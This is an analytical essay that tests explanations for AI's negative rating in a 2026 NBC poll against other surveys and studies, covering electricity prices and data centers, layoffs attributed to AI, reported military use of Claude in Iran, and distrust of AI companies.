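NBC's published scores suggest that age matters more than sex. If women over 50 were as negative as younger women, at -41, men under 50 would have to score about +2 for the whole sample to average -20. It would then be very hard for voters aged 18 to 34, about half of them men, to average -44. If women over 50 instead matched men over 50, at +2, men under 50 would have to score about -48, which fits the youth score much better. The actual scores probably fall between these two cases, because Smith named women under 50 as one of the most negative groups and didn't name men under 50.

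Class is a more serious rival explanation, and Roberts raised it too. If upper-class voters averaged +2, everyone else must have averaged about -25. Fox News found a similar divide, with 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewing AI favorably, compared with 43% overall. Well-off people may fear losing a job less because they have savings to fall back on, but they may also like AI for reasons unrelated to that fear, such as using it at work or owning shares in companies that profit from it.

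Class and jobs are also hard to separate, because AI could hurt poorer workers without putting them out of work. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment in occupations with heavy AI use, but it estimated a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023, concentrated among the lowest earners. That would fit the class divide in the poll, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, so the evidence on wages is no more settled than the evidence on hiring.

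## Futurism on electricity bills and layoffs

Victor Tangermann's Futurism article also mentions jobs but lists more grievances than NBC's pollsters did. Tangermann wrote that the industry's obsession with AI had "driven up electricity bills, been used to justify mass layoffs" and helped the US military choose targets in Iran. The article calls AI "insufferable and practically inescapable" and says its critics range from average Americans to top AI researchers.

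Saying that companies used AI to justify layoffs is a weaker claim than saying AI caused them, since a company can give a false reason. Tangermann first stated as fact that AI had driven up electricity bills, but by the end of the article he described them as "allegedly skyrocketing." In Fortune, Angelo wrote without hedging that AI's demand for power "has spiked Americans' utility bills."

Tangermann also described a growing split between excited company leaders and employees who must use AI, often against their will, and may be making their own jobs redundant. The article gives no evidence for this, though some employers do push the technology. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) mentions Amazon workers gaming an internal AI leaderboard. But if compulsory use were a major cause of AI's poor rating, office workers should be among its harshest critics. Professionals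 and managers used AI more than any other group NBC reported, and Roberts noted that dislike of AI fell as education rose. These findings count against the explanation, but only indirectly.

The last complaint in the article is about "unbearable noise" near data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Tangermann blamed gas turbines brought in to cool the chips, but the turbines generate electricity, some of which powers the cooling. Few people live close enough to hear the noise. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a Milltown poll in which only 8% of people who opposed having a data center near their home knew of one already there. Electricity bills could affect far more people, because a data center can change what households many miles away pay for power.

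### How a data center changes a household's bill

The Institute for Energy Research's *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026) cites government-funded estimates that US data centers consumed about 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018 and 176 in 2023. By 2024 they used about 5% of the country's electricity. That demand can raise or lower household bills.

Data centers raise electricity bills partly through capacity auctions. A grid operator needs enough power plants to meet the highest demand of the year, so in some regions it pays owners to promise that their plants will be available. Owners submit offers, and the operator accepts the cheapest ones until it has enough capacity. It then pays every accepted plant the highest price it accepted. If demand from new data centers forces the operator to accept a more expensive offer, the price rises for all the capacity it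 buys, including capacity from plants built decades ago. Electricity suppliers pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to customers.

The clearest example is PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, plus Washington, DC. Between its auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, the price rose from about $29 to about $270 per megawatt of capacity per day. Suppose a household is responsible for 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) of peak demand, and its supplier passes on the whole increase:

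0.003 × ($270 − $29) × 365 ≈ $264 a year

That comes to about $22 a month. Data centers caused only part of the increase, and not every supplier in the region buys all its capacity at the auction price, so the figure is a rough estimate of the effect.

A large data center may also need new equipment, such as its own substation, transmission lines or a power plant, and the utility recovers the cost over many years through its rates. Regulators divide this cost between households, shops and offices, and industry, often according to each group's share of peak demand. They can make the data center pay for equipment built only for its use. If they spread the cost across all customers instead, households can end up subsidizing the data center. Households can also pay more if a utility builds for a data center that never opens, because someone still has to pay for the equipment.

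But a data center can also lower bills. Much of the cost of electricity is fixed: the utility has to pay for its poles, wires and power plants however much power it sells. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it needs to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data center then buys another billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $50 million a year in fixed costs, the charge falls to about 9.5 cents:

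($1,000 million + $50 million) / 11,000 million kWh ≈ $0.095

If serving the data center adds $150 million in fixed costs, the charge rises to about 10.5 cents. At $100 million, the charge stays the same because each new kilowatt-hour adds as much fixed cost as the old average. So data centers tend to lower rates where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where the utility has to build a lot of expensive equipment.

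### What studies of electricity prices found

Through 2024, the national evidence mostly contradicts Futurism. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024. Energy Central's *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* reported their finding that retail prices rose about 23% nationally, much of it in line with inflation. According to the American Public Power Association, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose in states where use shrank.

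The researchers mainly attributed higher electricity prices to the cost of poles, wires and other grid equipment and the cost of protecting them against disasters, according to a press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025). Transmission costs nearly tripled between 2005 and 2024, and distribution costs more than doubled, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Study* (2025). Much of that rise came before the AI boom.

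This comparison can't establish that data centers lowered prices. Companies like to build where electricity is cheap, so data centers could be raising prices that would otherwise be even lower. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, by Watten, Bistline and Blanford, tried to address this problem. All three work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

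Their method relies on a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Companies later laid fiber-optic cable along those highways, and data centers need fast connections, so states with more planned highway miles attracted more data centers. The plan itself shouldn't affect today's electricity prices, except through population and economic activity, which the researchers adjusted for. They could therefore use planned mileage to isolate differences in data center growth unrelated to cheap power.

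The researchers found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 3.5%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by about 160% between 2019 and 2024, and they concluded that this had lowered prices by roughly 6%. That looks slightly high, since growth of 160% is about 1.4 doublings, which would lower prices by closer to 5%.

The highway method could also mislead, because larger states tend to have more miles of highway, and some of them, like Texas, also have plenty of cheap gas and wind power. The result held after adjustments for the types of power plant that states had built, which partly addresses this concern. State averages can still hide higher bills in particular towns. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consulting firm E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average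 increase in rates in a subset of counties after their first data center arrived.

The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, found no statistically significant link between the number of data centers in a state and its electricity prices. This evidence is weaker because it counts a small server facility the same as a giant AI campus and doesn't account for companies choosing places with cheap electricity.

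PJM is the main exception to the reassuring findings. A county planning document posted by the conservation group WWALS (2026) contrasted PJM with North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, where commercial and industrial demand grew substantially but prices fell. Data centers were one of several causes of PJM's higher capacity prices. E3's own analysis also found that load growth, mainly from data centers, contributed to the increase.

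Timing partly explains why these results differ. The Berkeley and highway studies use data only through 2024, so they exclude the episode that best supports Futurism's claim, the higher PJM capacity price that took effect in June 2025. They also cover a period when data centers were smaller and grids had more spare capacity, and Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for the much larger AI facilities now under construction. In December 2025, Ryan Wiser, a researcher at Berkeley, said of the likely effect on prices, "It could go either way" (Wiser 2025, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*).

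When Tangermann wrote the article, AI had probably added to electricity bills in PJM's territory, home to about a fifth of Americans. There was little evidence that it had done so across the country, so the article's version of the claim with "allegedly" is more accurate than the one without it.

People can still dislike AI over electricity bills that it didn't raise. Volcovici and Lange reported that 77% of respondents in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents. But a poll taken closer to NBC's suggests that other worries were stronger. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) asked people in March how they thought AI would affect various parts of life. The net score, positive expectations minus negative ones, was -20 for their electric bill and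 -49 for the number of jobs in the US. Climate Power campaigns on energy and climate, so it had reason to look for anger about electricity.

The age differences in NBC's poll are another problem for the explanation. Older voters are more likely to own a house and pay to heat and cool it, but men over 50 were far less negative about AI than voters under 35. A higher bill may strain young voters more because they have less money, but many live with their parents or share an apartment, so it would be odd if electricity bills made them the most hostile group in the poll. A better test would compare ratings of AI inside and outside PJM's territory.

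### What people think of data centers

NBC's Decision Desk asked more than 7,000 adults about data centers in September 2026. KYMA reported that 45% strongly opposed having one built in their area and 9% strongly supported it. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) put total opposition at 69% in what appears to be the same survey, which the online polling company SurveyMonkey conducted.

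The other results were just as negative. Overall, 70% of respondents felt more worried than excited about AI, including majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (64%). 56% said a school that prohibits AI would prepare students for the future better than one that integrates it, and 81% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Respondents were also negative about subjects other than AI, with 64% disapproving of Trump's performance and 69% disapproving of how he had handled the war with Iran.

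With 7,000 people, sampling error alone would move these results by only about 1.2 points, so the choice of questions matters more. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) offered a middle answer in July and found that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, 14% were more excited, and 22% were neither. NBC's 70% may include some people who would have picked a middle answer had it been offered.

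Opposition to local data centers has grown quickly across four polls in which the news site Heatmap asked registered voters the same question. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 42% were opposed to one in August 2025, 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August. The August 2026 poll had 2,045 respondents and a margin of error of 2.3 points, so chance can't explain the 33-point rise. Politicians have noticed. TechRadar reported that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data center construction, and New York's governor ordered a one-year pause on new facilities.

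It is less clear how strong the opposition was in March, when NBC asked about AI. Heatmap's 51% came from February. Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 48% of Americans in a March Gallup poll were strongly opposed and seven in 10 were opposed overall, a much higher total than Heatmap had found. Gallup asked about AI data centers specifically, which may have made a difference. A Politico poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* found that many people would support a local data center even if it raised their bills a bit, and that many didn't know much about the facilities. In the Milltown poll that Axios reported in June, slightly more people supported a data center near their home (38%) than opposed it (34%), though 49% also supported a temporary ban on new ones. The wording of a question can change the result a lot when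 opinions are this unsettled.

### Do people dislike data centers because they dislike AI?

In NBC's September survey, 70% of adults were more worried than excited about AI and 69% opposed a local data center, so at least 39% must have held both views. In the data in TechRadar's article, net support for local data centers was -75 among Democrats and -43 among Republicans. NBC had found in March that Democrats also rated AI much lower than Republicans did.

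The results by education, however, suggest that opposition to data centers doesn't come mostly from dislike of AI. Emerson found that 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centers, compared with 72% of those with college degrees and 37% of those with a high school degree. In NBC's poll, by contrast, dislike of AI fell as education rose.

The trends don't match well either. Emerson found that opposition to data centers rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Views of AI itself changed less over a similar period. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, AI's favorable share fell from 49% in December to 42% in September. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, called this a dramatic drop, but it is only a third the size of the increase Emerson found. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*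 (2026) likewise found that opposition to data centers grew between spring and summer while other views of AI hardly changed.

People's stated reasons also suggest that they see data centers as a separate issue. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* summarized Gallup's results for people concerned about local construction. Half of them cited the drain on resources (18% water, 18% energy and 14% wider environmental effects), while only 14% gave a negative view of AI itself as their main concern. A general dislike of large industrial buildings near homes, which is common whatever happens inside them, can't fully explain the opposition. Rowe (2026), in *Vast majority of Americans oppose data centers while using AI*, reported a September poll in which data centers were the least popular of five types of large development.

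Opposition to data centers could also lead people to dislike AI, for example if they first hear about it through a fight over a local water supply. These fights could affect AI's image more as they spread, but much of the growth in opposition came after NBC's March poll and can't have affected the results.

### Layoffs that employers blamed on AI

Tangermann's claim that companies have used AI to justify layoffs is easier to check. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason employers give. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

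By this measure, the claim is true. BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025) reported the 2025 figures through November, and Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gave total cuts for the same months of 2026. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the firm's latest report, gave the number of 2026 cuts that employers attributed to AI.

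| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

AI's share of announced job cuts roughly quadrupled, partly because other cuts fell, especially in government. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the 142,393 they attributed to AI would have been 12% of the total.

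The count leaves out companies that shrink by not replacing people who quit, as well as companies that replace workers with AI but don't say so. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out the same limits in a separate Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Goldman also modeled AI's net effect on employment, including effects that companies never announce, and as of June estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

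The count can also be too high, because nobody checks whether the employer's reason is true. Executives may prefer to say that AI has made their company more efficient than to admit that sales are weak or that they hired too many people. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data doesn't show AI replacing workers en masse. That is consistent with some employers exaggerating AI's role, but doesn't prove it. Even if all 142,393 attributions were accurate, the cuts would be hard to spot in a country where employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month.

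The monthly swings are a better reason for caution. The number of job cuts attributed to AI fell 30-fold between May and October, then rose 16-fold in November, but AI's ability to replace workers didn't change that much. A few large announcements can move the total. In November, Procter & Gamble said it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan may account for most of the month's AI total, even though few of those workers have lost their jobs yet.

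Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, offered a third possibility in April. Whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, Challenger said, "the money for those roles is." If a company laid off 500 people to help pay for chips and data centers, AI would be the reason for the cuts even if the company had no software that could do their work. This seems plausible given that companies' AI-related investment has passed $1 trillion for the year, by Goldman's count, although the layoff figures can't show how often it happens.

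People can resent AI over layoffs it didn't cause, so which account is right may not matter much for explaining the NBC poll. Tangermann's weaker claim about layoffs is therefore more useful, since it requires only that employers blame AI and that the public believes them.

The timing of the layoffs gives Tangermann's explanation less support. Subtracting the 2026 figure from the firm's running total of 214,218 leaves about 71,800 cuts attributed to AI from 2023 through 2025. That's fewer than one for every 3,000 American adults, so a sample of 1,000 voters would probably have included nobody who had lost a job that way. Two-thirds of all the cuts came in 2026, most of them after the poll. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* reports that AI became the most commonly cited reason in March, with 15,341 cuts, but that figure came out on April 2, after the poll. If layoffs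 lowered AI's rating in NBC's poll, they must have done so mostly through news stories, warnings from executives and fear of future layoffs.

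## Futurism on military targeting in Iran

Tangermann's opening list included electricity bills and layoffs, and ended with AI having "even helped the US military determine where to drop bombs on Iran." Tangermann later wrote that the "optics" of this were "certainly not helping," but that it "remains unclear" how much the subject mattered to the people polled. The article includes no such caveat for any other cause.

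The warning was sensible, because the war began on the second day of NBC's interviewing. Tangermann also mentioned a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military's use of AI. The quarrel had become public shortly before the war. The AI model that reportedly helped plan the strikes was Anthropic's Claude, which the government had just banned.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply Claude to the Pentagon, and it wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic sues in federal court* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses." Officials threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

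*Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported how the talks collapsed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands. The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon got six months to phase out Claude, so the model was still running in military systems when the attack on Iran began on February 28.

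### What AI reportedly did

The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The command declined to comment on specific systems.

The Washington Post soon gave more detail. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), The News International's summary of the Post's report, describes Claude as part of the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that draws on satellite images, surveillance and other classified data. A passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026) adds that during the planning, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

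A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* described a more modest role for Claude, saying that it mainly sifts and summarizes intelligence reports and that humans still run the targeting process. Anthropic's terms also require humans to make any decisions about targets.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. A person can approve every strike on a list that software drew up, so the main question is how closely anyone checks the list. The US hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Each check could have taken longer than that, because many people could have worked in parallel and planners had presumably approved many of the targets before the war.

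Experts disagreed about how much difference AI made. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies war, as saying that strikes of this speed and scale would have been "almost impossible" without AI. Jones also worried that AI would multiply errors. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the US could fight without AI, though this would be "less desirable."

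So Tangermann had good grounds for writing that AI "helped" the military decide where to bomb. The later phrase that the Pentagon used AI "to select targets" is riskier, because a reader could take it to mean that software made the final choice, which none of these reports established. CBS News couldn't verify whether the military had used Claude in a February 28 strike that hit a girls' school.

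NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that senior members of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the military, said they lacked a clear picture of AI's role in the war. Most voters NBC polled in the war's first four days can't have known much more.

### The news and the interviews, day by day

Good Morning America's *AI supported US targeting in Iran strikes, expert says* (2026), a television segment on Claude's use in intelligence analysis and targeting, aired on March 2, while NBC was still polling. But much of the detail came too late to affect the poll. Central Command's account of its AI tools appeared on March 5 in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

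| Date in 2026 | News | NBC's poll |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei rejects the Pentagon's terms | |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce penalties against Anthropic | Interviewing begins |
| February 28 | The US and Israel attack Iran | Pollsters add questions about Iran |
| March 2 | Good Morning America covers Claude's role in targeting | Interviewing continues |
| March 3 | Fortune publishes experts' concerns about AI in the war | Interviewing ends |
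| March 4 | Reece quotes the Post on the "hundreds of targets" | |
| March 5 | Central Command describes its use of AI tools | |
| March 9 | Anthropic files two lawsuits against the government | Futurism reports AI's rating |

In September, a federal appeals court ruled 2-1 that the Pentagon had acted lawfully, and on October 13 Anthropic petitioned against the decision, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

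### Could the war have moved the poll?

The poll accidentally allows a before-and-after comparison. The 753 people who rated Iran for Hart Research Associates/Public Opinion Strategies all answered on February 28 or later, which means about 247 answered on February 27, before the attack. All 1,000 rated AI, so the pollsters could compare AI's net score on the first day with its score on the other four.

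To see how large a change this comparison could detect, count each positive rating as +1, each negative rating as -1 and everything else as 0. The variance of these scores, a measure of how widely they spread, comes from the same expression as the margin of error on a net score:

0.26 + 0.46 − (0.26 − 0.46)² = 0.68

The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is then

1.96 × √(0.68 / 247 + 0.68 / 753) ≈ 0.119

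or about 12 points. A smaller difference between the first day and the rest could easily be chance. Even a real shift of 12 points would pass this test only about half the time, because luck would push the measured difference below the threshold in the other half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, it would need to be about 17 points.

NBC doesn't appear to have published this split. The questionnaire gives only one set of AI ratings, for the full sample.

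But the full sample's score of -20 limits how much of AI's unpopularity the war could explain. If AI's score was 12 points lower after the attack, it must have been about -11 on February 27 and -23 afterward to average -20, so AI would have been unpopular before the attack. For the war to explain the entire negative score, AI would have needed a score of zero on February 27 and about -27 over the next four days. Voters' opinion of a technology that most of them had recently used is unlikely to fall that far over a weekend, and the pollsters would probably have noticed if it had.

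Even with the daily figures, the comparison would have some weaknesses. People who answer a pollster on a Friday may differ from those who answer on a weekend. Voters interviewed on February 28 could have heard about the attack without hearing that AI was involved, which would dilute any effect. A drop in AI's ratings might only mean that the war put people in a bad mood. The pollsters could check this by seeing whether ratings of other subjects, such as the pope, fell too.

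The comparison would show even less about the Anthropic quarrel. The quarrel was already in the news on February 27, so any harm it had done by then would appear in both groups.

Interviewers asked about Trump's handling of "the situation in Iran" before asking voters how they felt about AI, so thoughts of the war may have influenced some of the AI ratings. But that Iran question didn't mention AI, and the two questions about whether the US should have attacked came only after voters had rated AI and weighed its risks.

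### How many voters were following the story?

The Anthropic quarrel could only change the opinions of people who had heard about it. Two days before NBC started interviewing, Morning Consult asked 1,976 adults about the quarrel for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that The Washington Times cited on jobs. *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that only 12% had heard "a lot" about it, while 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all." Trump's order and the war must have raised awareness from that low level over the next few days.

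RMG Research conducted the closest survey after NBC's, interviewing 1,000 registered voters online on March 9 and 10 for the Napolitan News Service (2026). It asked how closely they had been following news about AI programs used by the US government. Fifteen percent answered "very closely," 38% "somewhat closely," 28% "not very closely" and 13% "not at all closely," while 6% were unsure.

In total, 53% were following the subject at least somewhat closely. That figure probably overstates how many of NBC's respondents knew about AI in the Iran strikes, because the question covered every government use of AI, from weapons to paperwork, and people tend to exaggerate how much news they follow. The survey also came after almost another week of coverage.

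If the news affected only the 15% who were following very closely, about a third of them would have had to move from positive to neutral, or from neutral to negative, to lower AI's net score by five points. If it affected the whole 53%, about one in 10 would have had to move. The second case is plausible, so low awareness makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

Napolitan's other results are more useful because the pollsters had asked before whether AI programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. In March, 12% answered "very good," 27% "somewhat good," 20% "somewhat bad" and 19% "very bad," while 12% chose neither and 11% were unsure. The net score fell 20 points between July 2025 and March 2026, but most of the drop had happened by December, when the Napolitan News Service (2025) also asked the question. The trend table published with the survey leaves out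 the December result, which makes it look as though the war could have caused the drop.

| Date | Good for America (%) | Bad for America (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35 | 34 | +1 |
| July 2025 | 48 | 28 | +20 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 40 | +1 |
| March 2026 | 39 | 39 | 0 |

The net score fell by 19 points between July and December, then by one point between December and March, a period that included both the quarrel and the start of the war. The margin of error on that last change is about eight points, so the war could have lowered the score somewhat without the survey detecting it. The share answering "very bad" rose from 16% to 19%, and "very good" fell from 15% to 12%, which might mean opinion was hardening, but chance alone could produce changes of about that size.

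This is the best available evidence against a large effect from the war. The same firm asked the same question of the same kind of sample both times, the second time more than a week into the fighting. Thinking AI is "good for America" isn't the same as feeling positive about it, which may partly explain why Napolitan's net score was zero while NBC's was -20. Still, if the bombing had made people dislike AI, it should also have made some of them think AI was bad for the country.

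The groups that liked AI also resembled those in NBC's poll. Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026) reports that 47% of men and 32% of women called AI good for the country, as did 56% of people with postgraduate degrees. It also reports that 38% of voters used AI daily or most days, 15% about once a week, 9% less often and 32% rarely or never, with 6% unsure.

The last question asked voters to choose the bigger risk. Forty-three percent picked letting companies develop AI with limited regulation. Even during a war, fewer voters (33%) picked the national security risk, that strict rules might let a country like China take the lead. Another 23% weren't sure. Forty-eight percent of Republicans were more worried about limited regulation, compared with 42% of Democrats.

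### Military AI as a longer-term cause

Tangermann's explanation could be right in the long run even if it is wrong about the March poll. AI might gradually become less popular as people learn about its military use, though few of them may have learned enough by March 3 to affect the poll.

Such news could add to existing public unease about military AI. In Morning Consult's survey, 79% of adults thought a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and only 21% wanted the US to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Quinnipiac also found concern about military AI later in March. But most people seem to object to machines that kill without human approval, which isn't what officials or reporters described in Iran. Confirmation that AI had picked the school as a target, for example, would probably harm AI's image far more than reports of software that sorts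 intelligence.

It's also unclear whether unease about military AI causes dislike of AI or results from it. Morning Consult asked about six worrying uses, including autonomous weapons, online tracking and misinformation, and between 53% and 56% of adults were "very concerned" about each. If weapons were a special source of anger, we'd expect more people to be very concerned about them than about the other uses. It seems more likely that people distrust AI in general and apply that distrust to whatever use a pollster mentions.

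The dispute could even have improved some people's view of the industry. When Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described it to 1,541 registered voters between March 8 and 12, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and 21% weren't sure. Democrats backed the company by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. If the dispute had affected AI's ratings mainly through opinions of Anthropic, Democrats should have viewed AI more favorably than Republicans did, but in NBC's poll they viewed it much less favorably. They may have been reacting to the military's use of AI instead, or they may have already disliked AI.

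Later polls can't show whether the war changed opinion of AI either. Navigator Research found that the share of people who viewed AI favorably fell between December and September, which is consistent with a slow effect from the war. But over those months, employers also blamed AI for far more layoffs, and opposition to data centers grew quickly. To separate these causes, pollsters would need to ask the same people about AI repeatedly and record what they had heard about its military use between surveys.

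## The Blaze on distrust the industry earned

Donald Kendal's opinion column in The Blaze puts more of the blame for AI's low rating on the companies that build it. Kendal directs the Glenn C. Haskins Emerging Issues Center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and was worried about AI well before NBC's poll. In November 2025, The Washington Times (2025) quoted him warning that "we are sleep-walking toward a digital dictatorship."

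### Kendal's argument

Kendal calls the public's unease a "perfect storm" with no single cause. One cause he names is science fiction, where films like *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* taught audiences to expect AI to escape human control. Another is the threat to jobs, because AI now seems able to do white-collar and creative work. He also blames AI slop, critics' name for low-effort text, images and video mass-produced with AI. Kendal thinks it has made an internet already full of spam and misinformation much worse.

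Kendal also thinks Americans distrust the companies themselves. The left has long been suspicious of corporate power. He traces the right's distrust to social media companies removing or restricting posts, which he calls censorship, and to ESG, the practice of investing by environmental, social and governance criteria. In his view, ESG convinced conservatives that technology and finance elites wanted to run the country without winning elections.

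AI leaders have added to the alarm by talking about catastrophe. Kendal cites Elon Musk on "only a 20% chance of annihilation," Anthropic's Dario Amodei on a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction. He compares these odds to Russian roulette, which is roughly accurate, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of being shot.

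Kendal's last and deepest worry is that AI could give a handful of companies, or the government, enormous power over other people's decisions. Software already influences what people read and buy, and he expects AI to extend that influence to politics and culture. As a first step towards regaining trust, he wants the industry to commit publicly to free speech, individual liberty and personal autonomy.

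Kendal misstates the poll's results when he writes that people view AI "more negatively than every U.S. politician and institution" in it. The Democratic Party had a lower net favorability than AI, as he had just said. If "more negatively" refers to the share of negative ratings, the claim is further off, because Trump, Vance, Harris, ICE and both parties all had larger negative shares. The line above the column, which an editor may have written, describes AI as "only slightly more popular than the ayatollahs in Iran." The pollsters asked about Iran, not its clerics, and Iran's score was far below AI's.

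### What "earned" could mean

In the same line, The Blaze says the industry "earned the people's distrust." This could mean the companies' conduct caused the distrust, or that they deserve it. Either could be true without the other. A company might deserve distrust for something the public never heard about, or lose trust by honestly admitting a danger.

To show that the companies' conduct caused the distrust, we'd want to see opinion fall after particular actions, or see people rate companies differently depending on how they behaved. Researchers could also tell some people what a company had done and compare their ratings with those of people who weren't told. Whether the companies deserve distrust depends on whether they keep promises, tell the truth about their products and make up for harm they cause. A poll can't show whether they do, because most people can be wrong about a company.

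Kendal's own list only partly supports the causal claim. AI companies didn't make *The Terminator*, ESG came mainly from investors, and the fights over censorship were about social media. Google and Meta both build AI and run social platforms, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no social network to moderate during those fights. If people distrust OpenAI because of what Facebook did, OpenAI's own conduct didn't cause that distrust.

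The warnings give Kendal his best argument that the distrust is deserved. Either executives are building something they think could kill enormous numbers of people, or they don't believe their own warnings and are misleading the public. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors do. That would excuse a company only if its competitors would build such AI anyway and its guardrails work, and few voters can judge either.

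### Science fiction and slop

The effect of science fiction is hard to measure because almost everyone has seen some. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular culture had polarized opinion about AI, but they were giving their impressions and had not measured the public's views.

The age results in NBC's poll don't support this part of Kendal's case. *2001* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, yet men over 50 were among the least negative groups. Old films alone also can't explain why opinion worsened in 2025, though they may have made people quicker to believe bad news about AI.

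Slop fits the poll's age pattern better. Young people presumably see more of it, and voters under 35 gave AI its lowest reported score. Anyone can also run into slop online, whereas very few voters had lost a job to AI by March. The word had spread so widely that the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025, as Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments* noted.

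None of this shows that slop lowered AI's rating. Pollsters could test the idea by comparing people of the same age who see a lot of slop with those who see little. It's also unclear how much AI companies are to blame. They supply the tools, but other people use them to make slop, and social media companies decide how widely to show it.

### How much do people trust the companies?

Bentley University and Gallup have tracked whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" in 2026.

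| Result | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly, all adults | 31 | 27 |
| Trust businesses, ages 18 to 29 | 30 | 20 |
| No trust in businesses at all, ages 18 to 29 | 29 | 41 |
| Trust businesses, Republicans | 41 | 35 |
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 31 | 39 |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18 to 29 | 36 | 47 |

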